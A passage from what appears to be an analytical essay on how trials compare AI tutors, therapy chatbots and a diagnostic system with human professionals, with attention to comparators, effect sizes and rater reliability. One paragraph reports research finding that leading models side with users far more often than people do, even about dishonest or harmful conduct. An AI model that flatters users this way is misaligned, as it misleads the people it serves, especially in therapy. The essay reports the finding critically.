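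In the therapy trial, the AI may have had an advantage in engagement. A student can open an app at midnight when anxiety is worst, but has to travel to a therapy group at a fixed time. For adults who have chosen to seek help, convenience may matter more than having someone to keep them on task.

Typing probably handicaps a human tutor more than it does an AI. A teacher in a room can hear hesitation, see a pupil's working and point to the line with the mistake. The tutors on Eedi had to infer the hesitation and the working from text and reply in text, which is the medium in which a language model works best. This is the right comparison for a school whose only alternative is chat tutoring, but it gives little evidence about an AI that replaces a tutor at the pupil's desk.

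### Whether the human arms performed normally

None of these trials appears to have checked its human group against the results that people normally achieve. Eedi's tutors were experienced teachers, and the Harvard instructors had high ratings from students, but neither experience nor ratings measure how much their pupils learned.

The Eedi trial comes closest to having an outside check on its human tutors. An earlier evaluation found that pupils who used Eedi's standard support made about two months of additional progress, and highly engaged pupils made about twice as much. However, that support includes hints and practice questions as well as tutors, so we can't tell from these results whether the 17 tutors in the trial were typical.

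Readers can make this check themselves for the therapy trial, and the human arm fails it on anxiety. It beat the waitlist by at most about 0.15 SD, far less than therapy usually does in waitlist trials. An AI that beat the human arm by 0.65 SD might still do no better than a group programme with ordinary results. The check is harder for Ennion and McLellan's trial, because no one has established how many more problems students usually solve with a teacher than with a search engine. It is impossible for the physics trial, which had no third group.

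## AI trials with no human arm

Most trials of AI tutors and therapists have no human group. Researchers compare the AI with a waitlist, an ordinary class or other software, and anyone who wants to know how it measures up to people has to take the human figure from different studies. This is an indirect comparison:

$$(A - C_1) - (H - C_2) = (A - H) + (C_2 - C_1)$$

$A$ and $H$ are the average outcomes with the AI and with a human, $C_1$ is the average outcome in the AI trial's comparison group, and $C_2$ is the average outcome in the human trials' comparison groups. Subtracting the human effect from the AI effect gives $(A - C_1) - (H - C_2) = (A - H) + (C_2 - C_1)$. The last term is zero only if the comparison groups did equally well. The patients and the measures also have to be alike, because $A$ and $H$ come from different people.

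Comparing effect sizes from trials with different control groups can produce a large error. In depression trials, an AI tested against a waitlist appears about 0.27 SD more effective than equally good therapists tested against usual care, because patients on a waitlist improve about that much less than patients receiving usual care.

Network meta-analysis is a more formal way to make indirect comparisons. It links treatments through the comparators they share. *Comparative Efficacy of Seven Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Patients with Depression* combined 198 trials this way. Most of the seven therapies had similar effects, which were moderate to large against a waitlist but small to moderate against usual care. Plessen and colleagues warn against combining different kinds of control in such a network, which would hide this difference.

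### Therabot's claim to match human therapy

Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, uses a generative language model trained on therapy dialogues written by experts. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested it on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 adults to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. The Therabot group received daily prompts to use the chatbot for the first four weeks, then had access without prompts for another four.

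Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average among Therabot users. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, compared the results to "gold-standard cognitive therapy with outpatient providers". But according to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, people on the waitlist, who did not use the chatbot, improved more than half as much as Therabot users. Over eight weeks, scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire fell by 4.22 points on the waitlist and by 7.93 points with Therabot.

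The published effect on depression, compared with the waitlist, was about 0.85 to 0.90 SD. After eight weeks, the groups' average changes differed by 3.71 points. Dividing that by the SD of the changes, about 6 points, gives a smaller effect of 0.62 SD. An effect of 0.90 would require a divisor of about 4.1 points, which probably comes from the researchers' statistical model. Meta-analysts of human therapy usually divide by the raw spread of scores, so 0.62 may be closer to what they would have recorded for this trial.

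The table subtracts each human figure from both versions of Therabot's effect. A positive number favours Therabot.

| Human figure for depression | Human effect | Therabot at 0.90 SD | Therabot at 0.62 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a waitlist | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.33 |
| Against a waitlist, corrected | 0.75 | +0.15 | −0.13 |
| Against usual care | 0.63 | +0.27 | −0.01 |
| Against usual care, corrected | 0.31 | +0.59 | +0.31 |

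Therabot looks clearly worse than a therapist, about as good, or nearly three times as effective, depending on the row and column. The first row is the fairest comparison because both effects are uncorrected and measured against a waitlist. In that row, Jacobson's claim looks reasonable based on the published effect, but Therabot achieved only about two-thirds of the human effect based on the raw changes.

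Even the favourable reading is imprecise. The trial included 142 people with depression. If they were split about evenly between the groups, the 95% confidence interval around 0.90 runs from roughly 0.55 to 1.25. Therabot could be anywhere from 0.40 SD worse than the human average to 0.30 SD better, even if that average were known exactly. A shortfall of 0.40 SD would be well above the 0.24 SD threshold for an effect that matters to patients.

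The results for anxiety are similar. The effect after eight weeks was 0.79 SD (interval 0.32 to 1.26), while CBT's effects in waitlist trials were above 0.94 SD.

### What still differs between Therabot and human trials

Even when the comparison uses the right row of the table, some remaining differences probably make Therabot look worse than it is. About 27% of participants were already receiving medication, psychotherapy or both, so the waitlist was partly a usual-care group. Its members also improved by about 0.7 SD, nearly twice as much as waitlist patients usually do, although the two figures use slightly different SDs. In the network meta-analysis of seven therapies, effects were much smaller in trials with at least 50 patients per group. Therabot's depression groups were probably larger than that, so the average effect from all waitlist trials, many of them small, may be too high a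 benchmark.

Other differences favor Therabot. Heinz and colleagues recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms, and about 60% of participants had a university degree. People who answer an advertisement for an AI therapist are probably more open to one than most patients. Waitlist trials of human therapy often recruit volunteers too, so this matters most when someone applies the claim to clinic patients.

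Therabot also had help from staff, who read its messages after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested a chatbot with clinical staff on call. Michael Heinz, the first author, told Dartmouth that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

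MindSite News' *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, a letter from the psychologist Linda Michaels, objects that Therabot's developer ran the trial and that the comparison group did nothing. Michaels argues that talking about one's problems usually helps, even to a pet or a diary. She has an allegiance too, since she chairs a network that promotes psychotherapy, but a comparison with a waitlist can't show whether Therabot's therapeutic methods helped or whether any attentive conversation would have done as well.

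Kabrel (2025), in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, suggests giving the comparison group a chatbot that converses but leaves out the therapy. Kabrel also wants direct trials against therapists with a non-inferiority margin, and at least 6 to 12 months of follow-up, because the eight-week Therabot trial was too short to show whether patients relapse.

Kabrel applies some criteria more strictly to AI than to human therapy. For example, Kabrel credits human therapy with proper blinding, although patients in those trials know whether they are seeing a therapist. Still, people may expect more from a fluent new technology than from ordinary CBT, and a control chatbot would help separate the effect of that expectation from the effect of the treatment.

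Dartmouth also reports that users felt a bond with Therabot like the one patients feel with therapists. The average score on the alliance questionnaire was 3.59, which Heinz and colleagues judged similar to scores in outpatient therapy. This is another indirect comparison, because nobody in the trial rated a human therapist. People may also mean something different by trust when they rate software.

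### Comparators that talk back

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (2026) reports a trial with a design close to Kabrel's. Researchers randomly assigned adults to use ChatMind (an app that delivers a structured, solution-focused therapy), ordinary ChatGPT, or no chatbot. They asked the two chatbot groups to hold nine conversations in three weeks.

| | ChatMind | ChatGPT | No chatbot |
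|---|---|---|---|
| People | 44 | 60 | 43 |
| Completed all nine conversations | 39% | 62% | |
| Effect on depression (PHQ-9), compared with no chatbot | 0.47 SD | 0.44 SD | |

Both chatbots reduced depression scores significantly, but the therapy app was only 0.03 SD better than ChatGPT. Without the ChatGPT group, readers might have credited the app's 0.47 SD reduction to solution-focused therapy. The result suggests that a general chatbot can produce most of that reduction.

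However, the evidence that the two chatbots performed equally well is weak. The interval for the difference between them runs from 0.46 SD in ChatMind's favour to 0.39 SD in ChatGPT's, and more than a third of participants did not complete the final survey. Participants were also told to talk to ChatGPT as if it were an AI therapist, so it was not a neutral companion. The trial therefore tests what ChatMind's design adds to a capable chatbot, not whether therapy adds anything to conversation.

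The researchers then compared these effects with psychotherapy's effects on depression, which they put at 0.11 to 0.61 SD. This comparison has the same problems as Therabot's. The volunteers were not in psychiatric treatment, and everyone in the group without a chatbot got ChatMind after three weeks, so it was in practice a waitlist group. The improvements of 2.7 and 2.5 points over that group were also smaller than the 3.3 points the researchers cite as the smallest difference patients would notice.

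Other trials have used comparators that are more demanding than a waitlist but less demanding than a second chatbot. In the first trial of Woebot, an earlier CBT chatbot with scripted replies, students who used it for two weeks improved by about 0.44 SD more than students who received only information, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. *Artificial intelligence as a predictive tool for mental health status* describes a trial with 83 students in which a chatbot outperformed self-help reading by 0.6 to 0.8 SD. With so few students, the true effect could easily be much smaller.

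Woebot's makers later isolated the effect of generative AI. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* reports a two-week trial in which 160 people used Woebot, half with generative AI and half with scripted replies. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had which version. This shows that researchers can blind a chatbot trial if both groups get a chatbot.

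### The seal with its robotics switched off

Researchers in dementia care faced the same problem years earlier with PARO, a robot that looks like a baby seal and responds to touch and sound. Any gain over usual care might come from the robotics, from holding something soft, or from the attention of the person who brings the robot.

Early trials used a wide range of comparators. One study of 30 residents, described in *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics*, compared PARO with a stuffed lion. Residents talked more to PARO than to the lion, but in both groups they also interacted more with staff. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* lists a trial that compared PARO with crafts, films or bingo and found no main effect on quality of life. That trial had 17 people in each group, and another, which compared PARO with reading, had nine in each.

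Wendy Moyle and colleagues then ran a much larger trial in Australian care homes. Some residents got PARO, others got the same seal with its robotics switched off, and the rest had usual care. Compared with usual care, PARO improved residents' pleasure and reduced the agitation that observers saw on video. Compared with the switched-off seal, its only clear advantage was that residents looked at and talked to it more. If the trial had compared PARO only with usual care, the results would have made the robotics seem responsible for benefits that a soft toy may largely provide.

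Neither comparison measures PARO against a person. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* compares weekly sessions with three sessions a week in six care homes. More sessions reduced the burden on caregivers, but the improvement in residents' symptoms was not significant. Both groups had PARO, so the result supports more frequent use in homes that already have one, but provides little evidence about whether to buy one.

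### An AI tutor that seemed to lower grades

Trials in teaching usually compare AI with whatever the course already provides. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial with 2,379 students at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. The researchers randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add an AI assistant to their course websites. The assistant used GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructor selected.

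Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections where students had access to the assistant than in sections of the same course without it. Across all courses, the drop was 0.29 SD, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Recorded participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, fell by 0.90 SD. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college.

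Researcher allegiance is unlikely to explain a result like this. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the university had built the assistant itself, and that its provost asked for the study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students.

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that the harm is too large to be credible. Only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it only once. The formula for the effect of receiving tutoring makes the difficulty plain. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, the effect on them would be

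$$\frac{-0.37}{0.15} \approx -2.5 \text{ SD}$$

which is larger than Bloom's two sigmas, in the opposite direction. For participation, the same calculation gives −6 SD. Students who asked a chatbot a few questions before an exam cannot plausibly have lost that much.

Access might have harmed students in other ways. An instructor who introduces an official AI tutor may seem to approve of AI in general, and students may then use ordinary ChatGPT for more of their work. Instructors may also have changed how they taught. Liu and colleagues say their results need to be read in light of wider AI use at the university. If students did turn to other chatbots, the trial measured the effect of the instructor's apparent approval more than the effect of the tutor.

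Chance is another possible explanation, because the trial randomised 30 instructors, and instructors set the grades. Suppose instructors' average grades vary by 0.40 SD for reasons unrelated to AI, such as how strictly they mark. With 15 instructors in each group, the standard error of the difference is $0.40\times\sqrt{2/15}\approx 0.15$ SD, however many students they teach. A gap of at least 0.29 SD could then arise by chance about one time in 20. Comparing sections of the same course removes differences between subjects but not between strict and lenient markers.

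Whatever caused the lower grades, most students did not have a tutor in any useful sense. The assistant answered questions directly unless the instructor switched it to a mode that guides students towards the answer, and only two instructors had that mode on at the end of term. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. The trial is a warning against adding a chatbot to a course website without further planning. Its result of −0.37 SD is not comparable with the gains from human tutoring, because human tutors in those trials met nearly all of their pupils.

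### How the comparator changes the result for AI tutors

AI tutors have done better in trials where the comparison students had less to work with. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students a textbook to prepare for an exam, with money at stake. Those who also had an AI tutor scored 0.23 SD higher. Students who could use it freely did better than those who had to read on their own first. A textbook alone is a weak comparison, since students on a real course also have teachers and classmates. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* found no significant difference in performance in a marketing course with conventional teaching.

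*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) used a more demanding comparison, with more than 6,000 American pupils. They all practised mathematics on the same software, but only some had AI help. According to FutureEd, the others could see a worked example after a mistake. All the pupils took a test a week later. Those with AI help worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. The researchers believe the AI helped because it took pupils through their mistakes, while a worked example is easy to skim. Both groups had the software, so the extra practice it provides cannot explain the AI's benefit.

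Pooled averages often hide these differences. A 2025 meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?*, estimated ChatGPT's effect on academic performance at about 0.71 SD. The published review of human tutoring by Nickow and colleagues reported 0.29 SD. Comparing the two figures directly would suggest that ChatGPT is more than twice as effective as a human tutor.

Weidlich and colleagues, in *ChatGPT in education*, checked whether each study behind that average clearly described what students did with ChatGPT and what the comparison group did instead, and whether its test measured learning. Few studies met all three requirements. The last is especially important with AI, because an essay written with ChatGPT's help may be better even if the student has learned nothing. The *LLAMA LIMA* meta-analysis of mathematics learning gives a more cautious estimate, an adjusted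 effect of 0.50 SD, but it also averages over many comparators.

Choosing which pupils to count can distort the comparison just as much. Barshay describes a study of Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor that a school district in Arizona offered to 6,000 pupils. About half of the pupils solved at least two problems a week, an unusually high share for educational software. They scored 0.11 SD higher on the state's standardised test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. That is twice the 0.055 SD gain from human tutoring in the eight-site American trial, but that trial was randomised, while the Goblins study compared keen users with pupils who may have been less motivated to begin with.

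### Trials of people working with AI

Some trials include people in both groups, or pair them with the AI, without measuring how well people do alone. SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* places these arrangements on a range from human tutors with AI support to software that pupils use by themselves. It concludes that the research so far supports using AI to help tutors more than using it to replace them.

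The two trials in *Access is Not Enough* tested what an adult or older pupil adds to an AI reading platform. One covered 174 children in after-school programmes, with programme staff as tutors. The other covered 181 children during the school day, with middle school pupils as tutors. The tutors checked in with small groups, encouraged them and fixed technical problems, which took up about half of each session, but they did not teach reading.

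Children with a tutor read 71% to 80% more stories than those who used the platform without one, but from a very low starting point. Over the whole study, the tutors added about 22 minutes of use per child in one district and 98 minutes in the other. The platform's provider says children start to benefit at about 30 minutes a week. Reading scores did not improve in either district.

The trials cannot show whether the AI itself taught anyone to read, because every child had the platform. No group had a tutor who taught reading directly, so a school with spare staff cannot use these results to decide whether those staff should supervise the software or teach reading themselves.

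The Tutor CoPilot trial is a cleaner test of AI as an assistant. J-PAL reports that researchers randomly gave 388 of the 783 tutors access to the tool's suggested replies, which the tutors could edit or ignore. After each session, pupils took a short test on the lesson.

| Pupils who passed the test | Tutor without AI | Tutor with AI | Approximate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tutors | 62% | 66% | 0.10 SD |
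| Lower-rated tutors | 56% | 65% | 0.21 SD |
| Less experienced tutors | 61% | 68% | 0.17 SD |

The last column uses the same conversion as for the Eedi trial. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year, so even a small gain could be good value. Tutors with the tool were more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking, while those without it were more likely to give away the solution strategy. However, the test was narrow and came straight after the lesson, and the study was not designed to detect an effect on the state exam.

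The pass rates of the human tutors' pupils also matter for any later comparison with AI alone. An AI tutor whose pupils passed 60% of these tests would do better than the lower-rated tutors but worse than the average tutor. It would do worse than both if they had Tutor CoPilot.

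## Expert ratings and test cases that measure no outcomes

Some of the boldest claims that AI outperforms professionals come from studies that do not follow up the pupil or patient. Researchers score what the AI and the humans said, or count how many test cases each solved. These studies are quick to run and can give both sides the same task. But the researchers choose the conditions the humans work under, and those can change the human score a great deal.

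### Six therapists and 26 sessions

The Limbic study had 227 participants, but its human therapist group was small. Six therapists gave 26 sessions in total, according to *An AI Outperformed Human Therapists in a Clinical Trial*, an article from Emora Health, which provides children's mental health care. If each participant had one session, about 200 of them talked to an AI.

Limbic reports that 74.3% of AI sessions scored higher than the top 10% of human sessions. There were 26 human sessions, so the top 10% is two or three sessions, and one therapist could have given all of them. The figure therefore doesn't compare the AI with the top 10% of therapists. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) reverses the claim, reporting that the AI did better than 74% of top human sessions.

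Taken at face value, the figure implies a huge gap. If AI and human scores both follow bell curves with the same spread, the difference between their averages is

$$\frac{\bar{x}_{AI}-\bar{x}_{H}}{SD} = z_{0.90}+z_{0.743} = 1.28+0.65 \approx 1.9$$

$z_{0.90}$ is the distance from the human average up to the start of the top tenth of human sessions, and $z_{0.743}$ is the distance from that point up to the AI average. Their sum is almost as large as Bloom's two sigmas.

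However, 26 sessions give only a rough estimate of the cutoff for the top tenth. The cutoff's standard error is about 0.34 SD, so a different 26 sessions of the same quality could easily have put anywhere from 50% to 90% of AI sessions above it. Sessions by the same therapist also tend to be alike, which makes the true range wider.

Limbic reports the 74.3% for "clinician wellbeing ratings", not for the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which measures skill in CBT. Models with Limbic's software also outscored the therapists on that scale, but the 43% lead Limbic reports for it is over the same models without the software, not over the therapists. Converting a percentage lead into standard deviations requires knowing how widely the scores varied.

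The comparison between models with and without the software is better supported than the comparison with therapists. It draws on far more sessions, and the software helped about equally with GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. Clinicians preferred the models with the software 83% of the time.

### Therapists who could only type

All the sessions took place by text, which kept the raters from knowing who was human, since a voice would have identified the therapists. But typing probably made the therapists less effective, as it may have done with the tutors on Eedi. The therapists couldn't hear a patient's tone or see a facial expression, and they had to write each reply while the patient waited.

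The scale may also favour the software because it gives marks for what the software was designed to do, such as setting an agenda and guiding patients to examine their own beliefs. Limbic's software takes each session through set stages, starting with an agenda, and revises the model's replies before the patient sees them. A therapist who skips a stage because the patient arrives upset may be making the right decision but might lose marks.

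The human baseline is therefore six CBT therapists working by text, with one session per participant. This is a reasonable baseline for a text-counselling service. To compare the AI with therapists in a clinic, researchers would need to let the therapists speak aloud with their patients. Raters could still read transcripts without being told which came from the AI, although the untidiness of spoken language might reveal which came from humans.

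### Why users rated AI and therapists alike

Clinicians rated the AI sessions higher than the human ones, but Emora Health reports that participants' scores for therapeutic alliance, the bond between patient and therapist, were statistically indistinguishable between the two.

That doesn't prove the scores were equal. If about 100 participants used the models with Limbic's software, the difference between their scores and those from the 26 human sessions has a standard error of 0.22 SD. The study could easily have missed an advantage of 0.40 SD in either direction. But it would almost certainly have detected the 1.9 SD gap implied by the clinicians' wellbeing ratings, so users and experts do seem to have judged the sessions differently.

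One likely reason is that clinicians and patients were looking for different things. A clinician notices whether a therapist has set an agenda, while a patient notices whether the therapist seems to understand. Patients may have had little basis for judgment after one session, and many people rate a polite, attentive stranger well. Participants in a double-blind study also presumably didn't know whether they were talking to a machine, so they couldn't have rated the AI lower for being one.

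Agreeableness may also have helped the AI, since people tend to like being agreed with. Quartz describes research by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who tested 11 leading models and found that they sided with users 49% more often than people did, even when users described something dishonest or harmful. Therapy often requires disagreement. Limbic's software may reduce the models' tendency to agree, since clinicians rated its sessions better at avoiding harm.

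The users' ratings of alliance may matter more than the clinicians' ratings of competence. Quartz cites a meta-analysis by Christoph Flückiger and colleagues of 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients, in which a stronger alliance was associated with better results across many kinds of therapy. Competence ratings predict recovery only weakly, as the evidence on human therapists showed. The AI matched the therapists on alliance, the measure with the steadier link to recovery, but did not beat them.

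### What Limbic's recovery figures add

Limbic also analysed 19,674 conversations with 8,920 people who used its app outside the trial. Among those with the most exposure to its clinical software, 52% recovered over about ten weeks, compared with 33% of those with less.

The study measured outcomes, but the researchers did not assign exposure at random. The app uses the clinical software most during structured therapy sessions, so people with high exposure had done more of those sessions. They may have been more motivated or less ill. Some were also seeing a human therapist in the National Health Service. Therapist Brief, a newsletter for clinicians, calls the study "Promising, Not Proven" and points out that the study's lead researchers work for the company that built the system.

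### Stored transcripts

Many studies have an AI respond to existing transcripts in the therapist's place, instead of recruiting therapists. *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (2026), for example, uses transcripts of licensed therapists role-playing with clients.

An AI that answers only the tenth message in a conversation has an advantage, because a human drew out the problem in the previous nine turns. It also never has to deal with the effects of its reply, so raters can give full marks to an insightful interpretation that would have made the patient defensive.

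For *Mind Companion*, Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026) built a talking avatar that delivers acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), a relative of CBT that teaches people to accept difficult thoughts and act on their values. They compared replies from three language models with what therapists had said in real ACT sessions. Eleven psychotherapists rated replies from the best model, GPT-5.2, above the therapists' replies on understanding, collaboration, interpersonal effectiveness and fit with ACT. An AI judge's assessment was similar.

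Only 38% of the human replies counted as faithful to ACT. The therapists may have drifted into other methods, in which case the study compared an AI doing ACT with people doing something else. But 38% could also be normal for good ACT. Therapists spend much of any session listening, checking facts and asking what happened next, and a reply such as "And how did your sister react?" isn't specific to any school of therapy. The model, by contrast, received instructions and passages from the ACT literature to shape its replies.

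To tell these explanations apart, raters would need to judge whole sessions for fidelity to ACT and compare them with sessions by therapists already known to deliver it well. The current human baseline is only what some therapists said at certain moments. Kamber and colleagues limit their claim to the verbal content of isolated replies and propose the avatar as a tool for supervised care.

A University of Toronto article describes a study in which a computer scored how similar an AI's replies were to those of a human therapist practising motivational interviewing, a method of helping people find their own reasons to change. This design treats the therapist's reply as the correct answer, so an AI can at best match the therapist, and a better reply would lose marks for being different.

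### Single replies and busy doctors

In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues published the best-known rating study, which didn't involve therapy. They had ChatGPT answer 195 questions that physicians had already answered on a Reddit forum. According to Quartz, health professionals judged 45.1% of the chatbot's replies empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians' replies. The raters preferred the chatbot's reply 78.6% of the time.

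An empathy rate of one in 22 is implausibly low for physicians' conversations in general. These physicians were answering strangers on a public forum in their spare time, and their median reply was 52 words, compared with 211 for ChatGPT. Quartz attributes the chatbot's advantage to this difference in length, which is plausible, but the figures alone can't prove it. Researchers could test this by asking both for 100-word replies and paying the physicians for their time.

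A 2025 study of couple therapy came closer to a fair test, because 13 licensed therapists wrote their replies for the study. The 830 people who rated the replies couldn't reliably tell the therapists' from ChatGPT's, and rated ChatGPT's higher on warmth and connection. But the raters were reading about someone else's relationship, and a reply that sounds caring to them might irritate a couple in the middle of an argument.

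*Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) notes that research on whole sessions had lagged behind these results for single empathetic replies. Whole-session results since then have been mixed. Clinicians rated the AI above therapists in the Limbic study, but some other studies have been less favorable. In one, reported by PsyPost, 65 students each had a 30-minute session with a chatbot, and researchers scored the chatbot on standard measures of therapist competence. It managed the basics but struggled to adapt to individual needs. The study had no human therapists, so it shows a weakness in the AI but not whether people would have done better.

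### Many raters, one session

In a study announced by the American Psychiatric Association (2025), 75 mental health professionals and trainees used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale to score two transcripts of text-based CBT, one from a human therapist and one from ChatGPT-3.5, which was already an old model at the time. They rated the therapist higher. The psychiatrist David Gratzer, describing what appears to be the same study, reports that 72% of the raters were students, 3% were psychiatrists, and someone had played the patient.

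Seventy-five raters sounds like a large sample, but the study contained only one human session. The uncertainty in a group's average rating has three sources:

$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{S\,k}$$

$T$ is the number of therapists, $S$ the number of sessions and $k$ the number of raters per session. The $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances between therapists, between sessions by the same therapist, and between raters of the same session.

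Suppose differences between therapists, sessions and raters account for 10%, 30% and 60% of the variation in individual ratings. With one session and 75 raters, the standard error is 0.64 SD, and 1,000 raters would only lower it to 0.63. With 26 sessions from six therapists and one rater per session, as few as the Limbic study could have had, it falls to 0.23. Adding raters gives a better measurement of the sessions in the study, but estimating how therapists in general perform requires more therapists and sessions.

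### How far raters agree

The assumption that rater disagreement makes up 60% of the variation comes from a study of tutoring. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) asked experienced tutors to rate 40 replies to pupils' mistakes without knowing who or what had written them. Six tutors scored each reply for how useful, how caring and how human it sounded.

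Cho and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in the scores that reflects real differences between replies. In the two sets of 20 replies, it was 0.81 and 0.77 for overall quality. These are good results, but they describe the average of six raters. The reliability of a single rater, $R_1$, follows from the reliability of the average of $k$ raters, $R_k$:

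$$R_1=\frac{R_k}{k-(k-1)R_k}=\frac{0.81}{6-5\times 0.81}\approx 0.42$$

For the second set it is 0.36, so about 60% of the variation in a single tutor's scores was noise, even though the average of all six was dependable.

Noise in the ratings makes an AI's advantage look smaller, because it widens the spread of scores and researchers divide the gap by that spread. A true gap of 1.0 SD between AI and human replies would appear as about 0.65 SD with one rater per reply and 0.90 SD with six. Two rating studies can therefore report different effects only because one had more raters. Limbic's summary doesn't include a figure for agreement among its 22 clinicians, which makes its results harder to compare with those of other studies.

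The tutors agreed least about which replies sounded human. Agreement was 0.64 and 0.58 for the average of six tutors, or about 0.20 for a single tutor. If the AI replies had been easy to recognise, the tutors would have agreed much more. This suggests that blinding can work well for single replies, though it may be harder to maintain over a whole session, where there are more chances to recognise the AI.

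### Expert and novice tutors

An AI's rank also depends on which humans it is compared with. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared how an expert tutor, a novice tutor and seven language models responded to the same mistakes. The data covered 296 conversations and 2,444 replies, but included novice replies for only 76 conversations.

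Human annotators had marked each reply from 0 to 2, separately, on whether it identified the mistake, showed where it was, gave guidance and made the next step clear. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun added up each reply's marks and compared the total with the average for replies to the same mistake, so that no tutor gained from getting easier pupils.

Experts scored clearly above average and novices clearly below. The best models came close to the experts, while the weakest, a small model called Phi-3, did about as badly as the novices. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. But the results show how much a headline can depend on which humans are chosen, since a model that falls short of expert tutors could still be reported to "outperform human tutors" if the study compared it only with novices.

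The study also found that the models were wordier and more polite than experts, and pressed pupils less to check their answers or explain their reasoning. Replies that pressed for accuracy and reasoning got higher marks, while very polite ones got lower marks. These findings are more useful to a developer than a single score because they show what to change.

These marks still don't measure learning. A tutor who tells a pupil exactly where the mistake is will score well. But if Eedi's explanation of its trial is right, pupils are better prepared for the next topic when they have to find the mistake themselves, so these marks could rank tutors in the wrong order.

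Cho and colleagues explain that in one of the datasets behind this research, the novices' replies came from real online lessons. Expert teachers later read the same conversations and wrote what they would have said. The experts had no pupil waiting and could think for as long as they liked, so an AI that matches their replies has matched experts working without time pressure. Part of the gap between experts and novices may also come from this extra time rather than from skill.

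A novice baseline also depends partly on what the novices read beforehand. Cho and colleagues recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics and had them reply to pupils' mistakes. Some first read steps that expert teachers had described in interviews, and others read steps that GPT-4o had generated from examples of tutoring. The second group's scores were closer to the experts'. However, GPT-4o did most of the scoring, which may have biased the results towards its own advice.

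### Microsoft's diagnostic test

In diagnosis, researchers can compare answers with the correct diagnosis instead of using ratings. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) on a test built from 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as puzzles for its readers.

Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The physician or AI then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file responds to these requests and reveals only what was asked for. If the published case doesn't mention a test that was ordered, the model invents a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the test wouldn't help. Physicians checked 508 of the model's answers and found eight possible problems,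 none of which gave away the diagnosis.

A second language model marks each diagnosis from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning that the patient's care would be largely unchanged by any error. To check this automated judge, physicians marked 56 of the AI's diagnoses and 56 from human participants. Nori and colleagues report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

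$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the share of diagnoses on which the judge and the physicians agreed, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.70 for the AI's diagnoses and 0.87 for the humans'. The 0.70 understates how closely they agreed. If both pass about 85% of the AI's answers, they will agree on roughly 75% by chance, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. They disagreed on five of the 112 diagnoses, and in four of those the physicians thought the judge had been too strict. Marking errors therefore can't explain much of the gap between the AI and the humans.

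The standard version of MAI-DxO solved 80% of cases and the most expensive version solved 85.5%, while physicians with a median of 12 years' experience averaged 20%. King and Nori (2025) wrote in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that the system was more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians, a figure that compares the best version of the AI with the average physician.

The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that there were 21 physicians. They worked without reference books, internet searches or colleagues. This rule is defensible because the answers to these cases are published and a search might find them. But the physicians could not look anything up, while the language model still had the benefit of the large part of the medical literature it absorbed in training. MAI-DxO also simulates a panel of five doctors who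 propose diagnoses, choose tests, challenge each other, watch the costs and check the work, whereas the physicians had nobody to challenge them.

The panel added little to accuracy, however. It solved 79.9% of cases, while OpenAI's o3, the model underneath, solved 78.6% by itself. The panel's main benefit was lower spending on tests and visits, which came to about $2,400 per case, compared with $7,850 for o3 alone and $2,963 for the physicians. So the simulated teamwork explains the savings better than it explains the accuracy gap with physicians.

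### How the physicians' score rose

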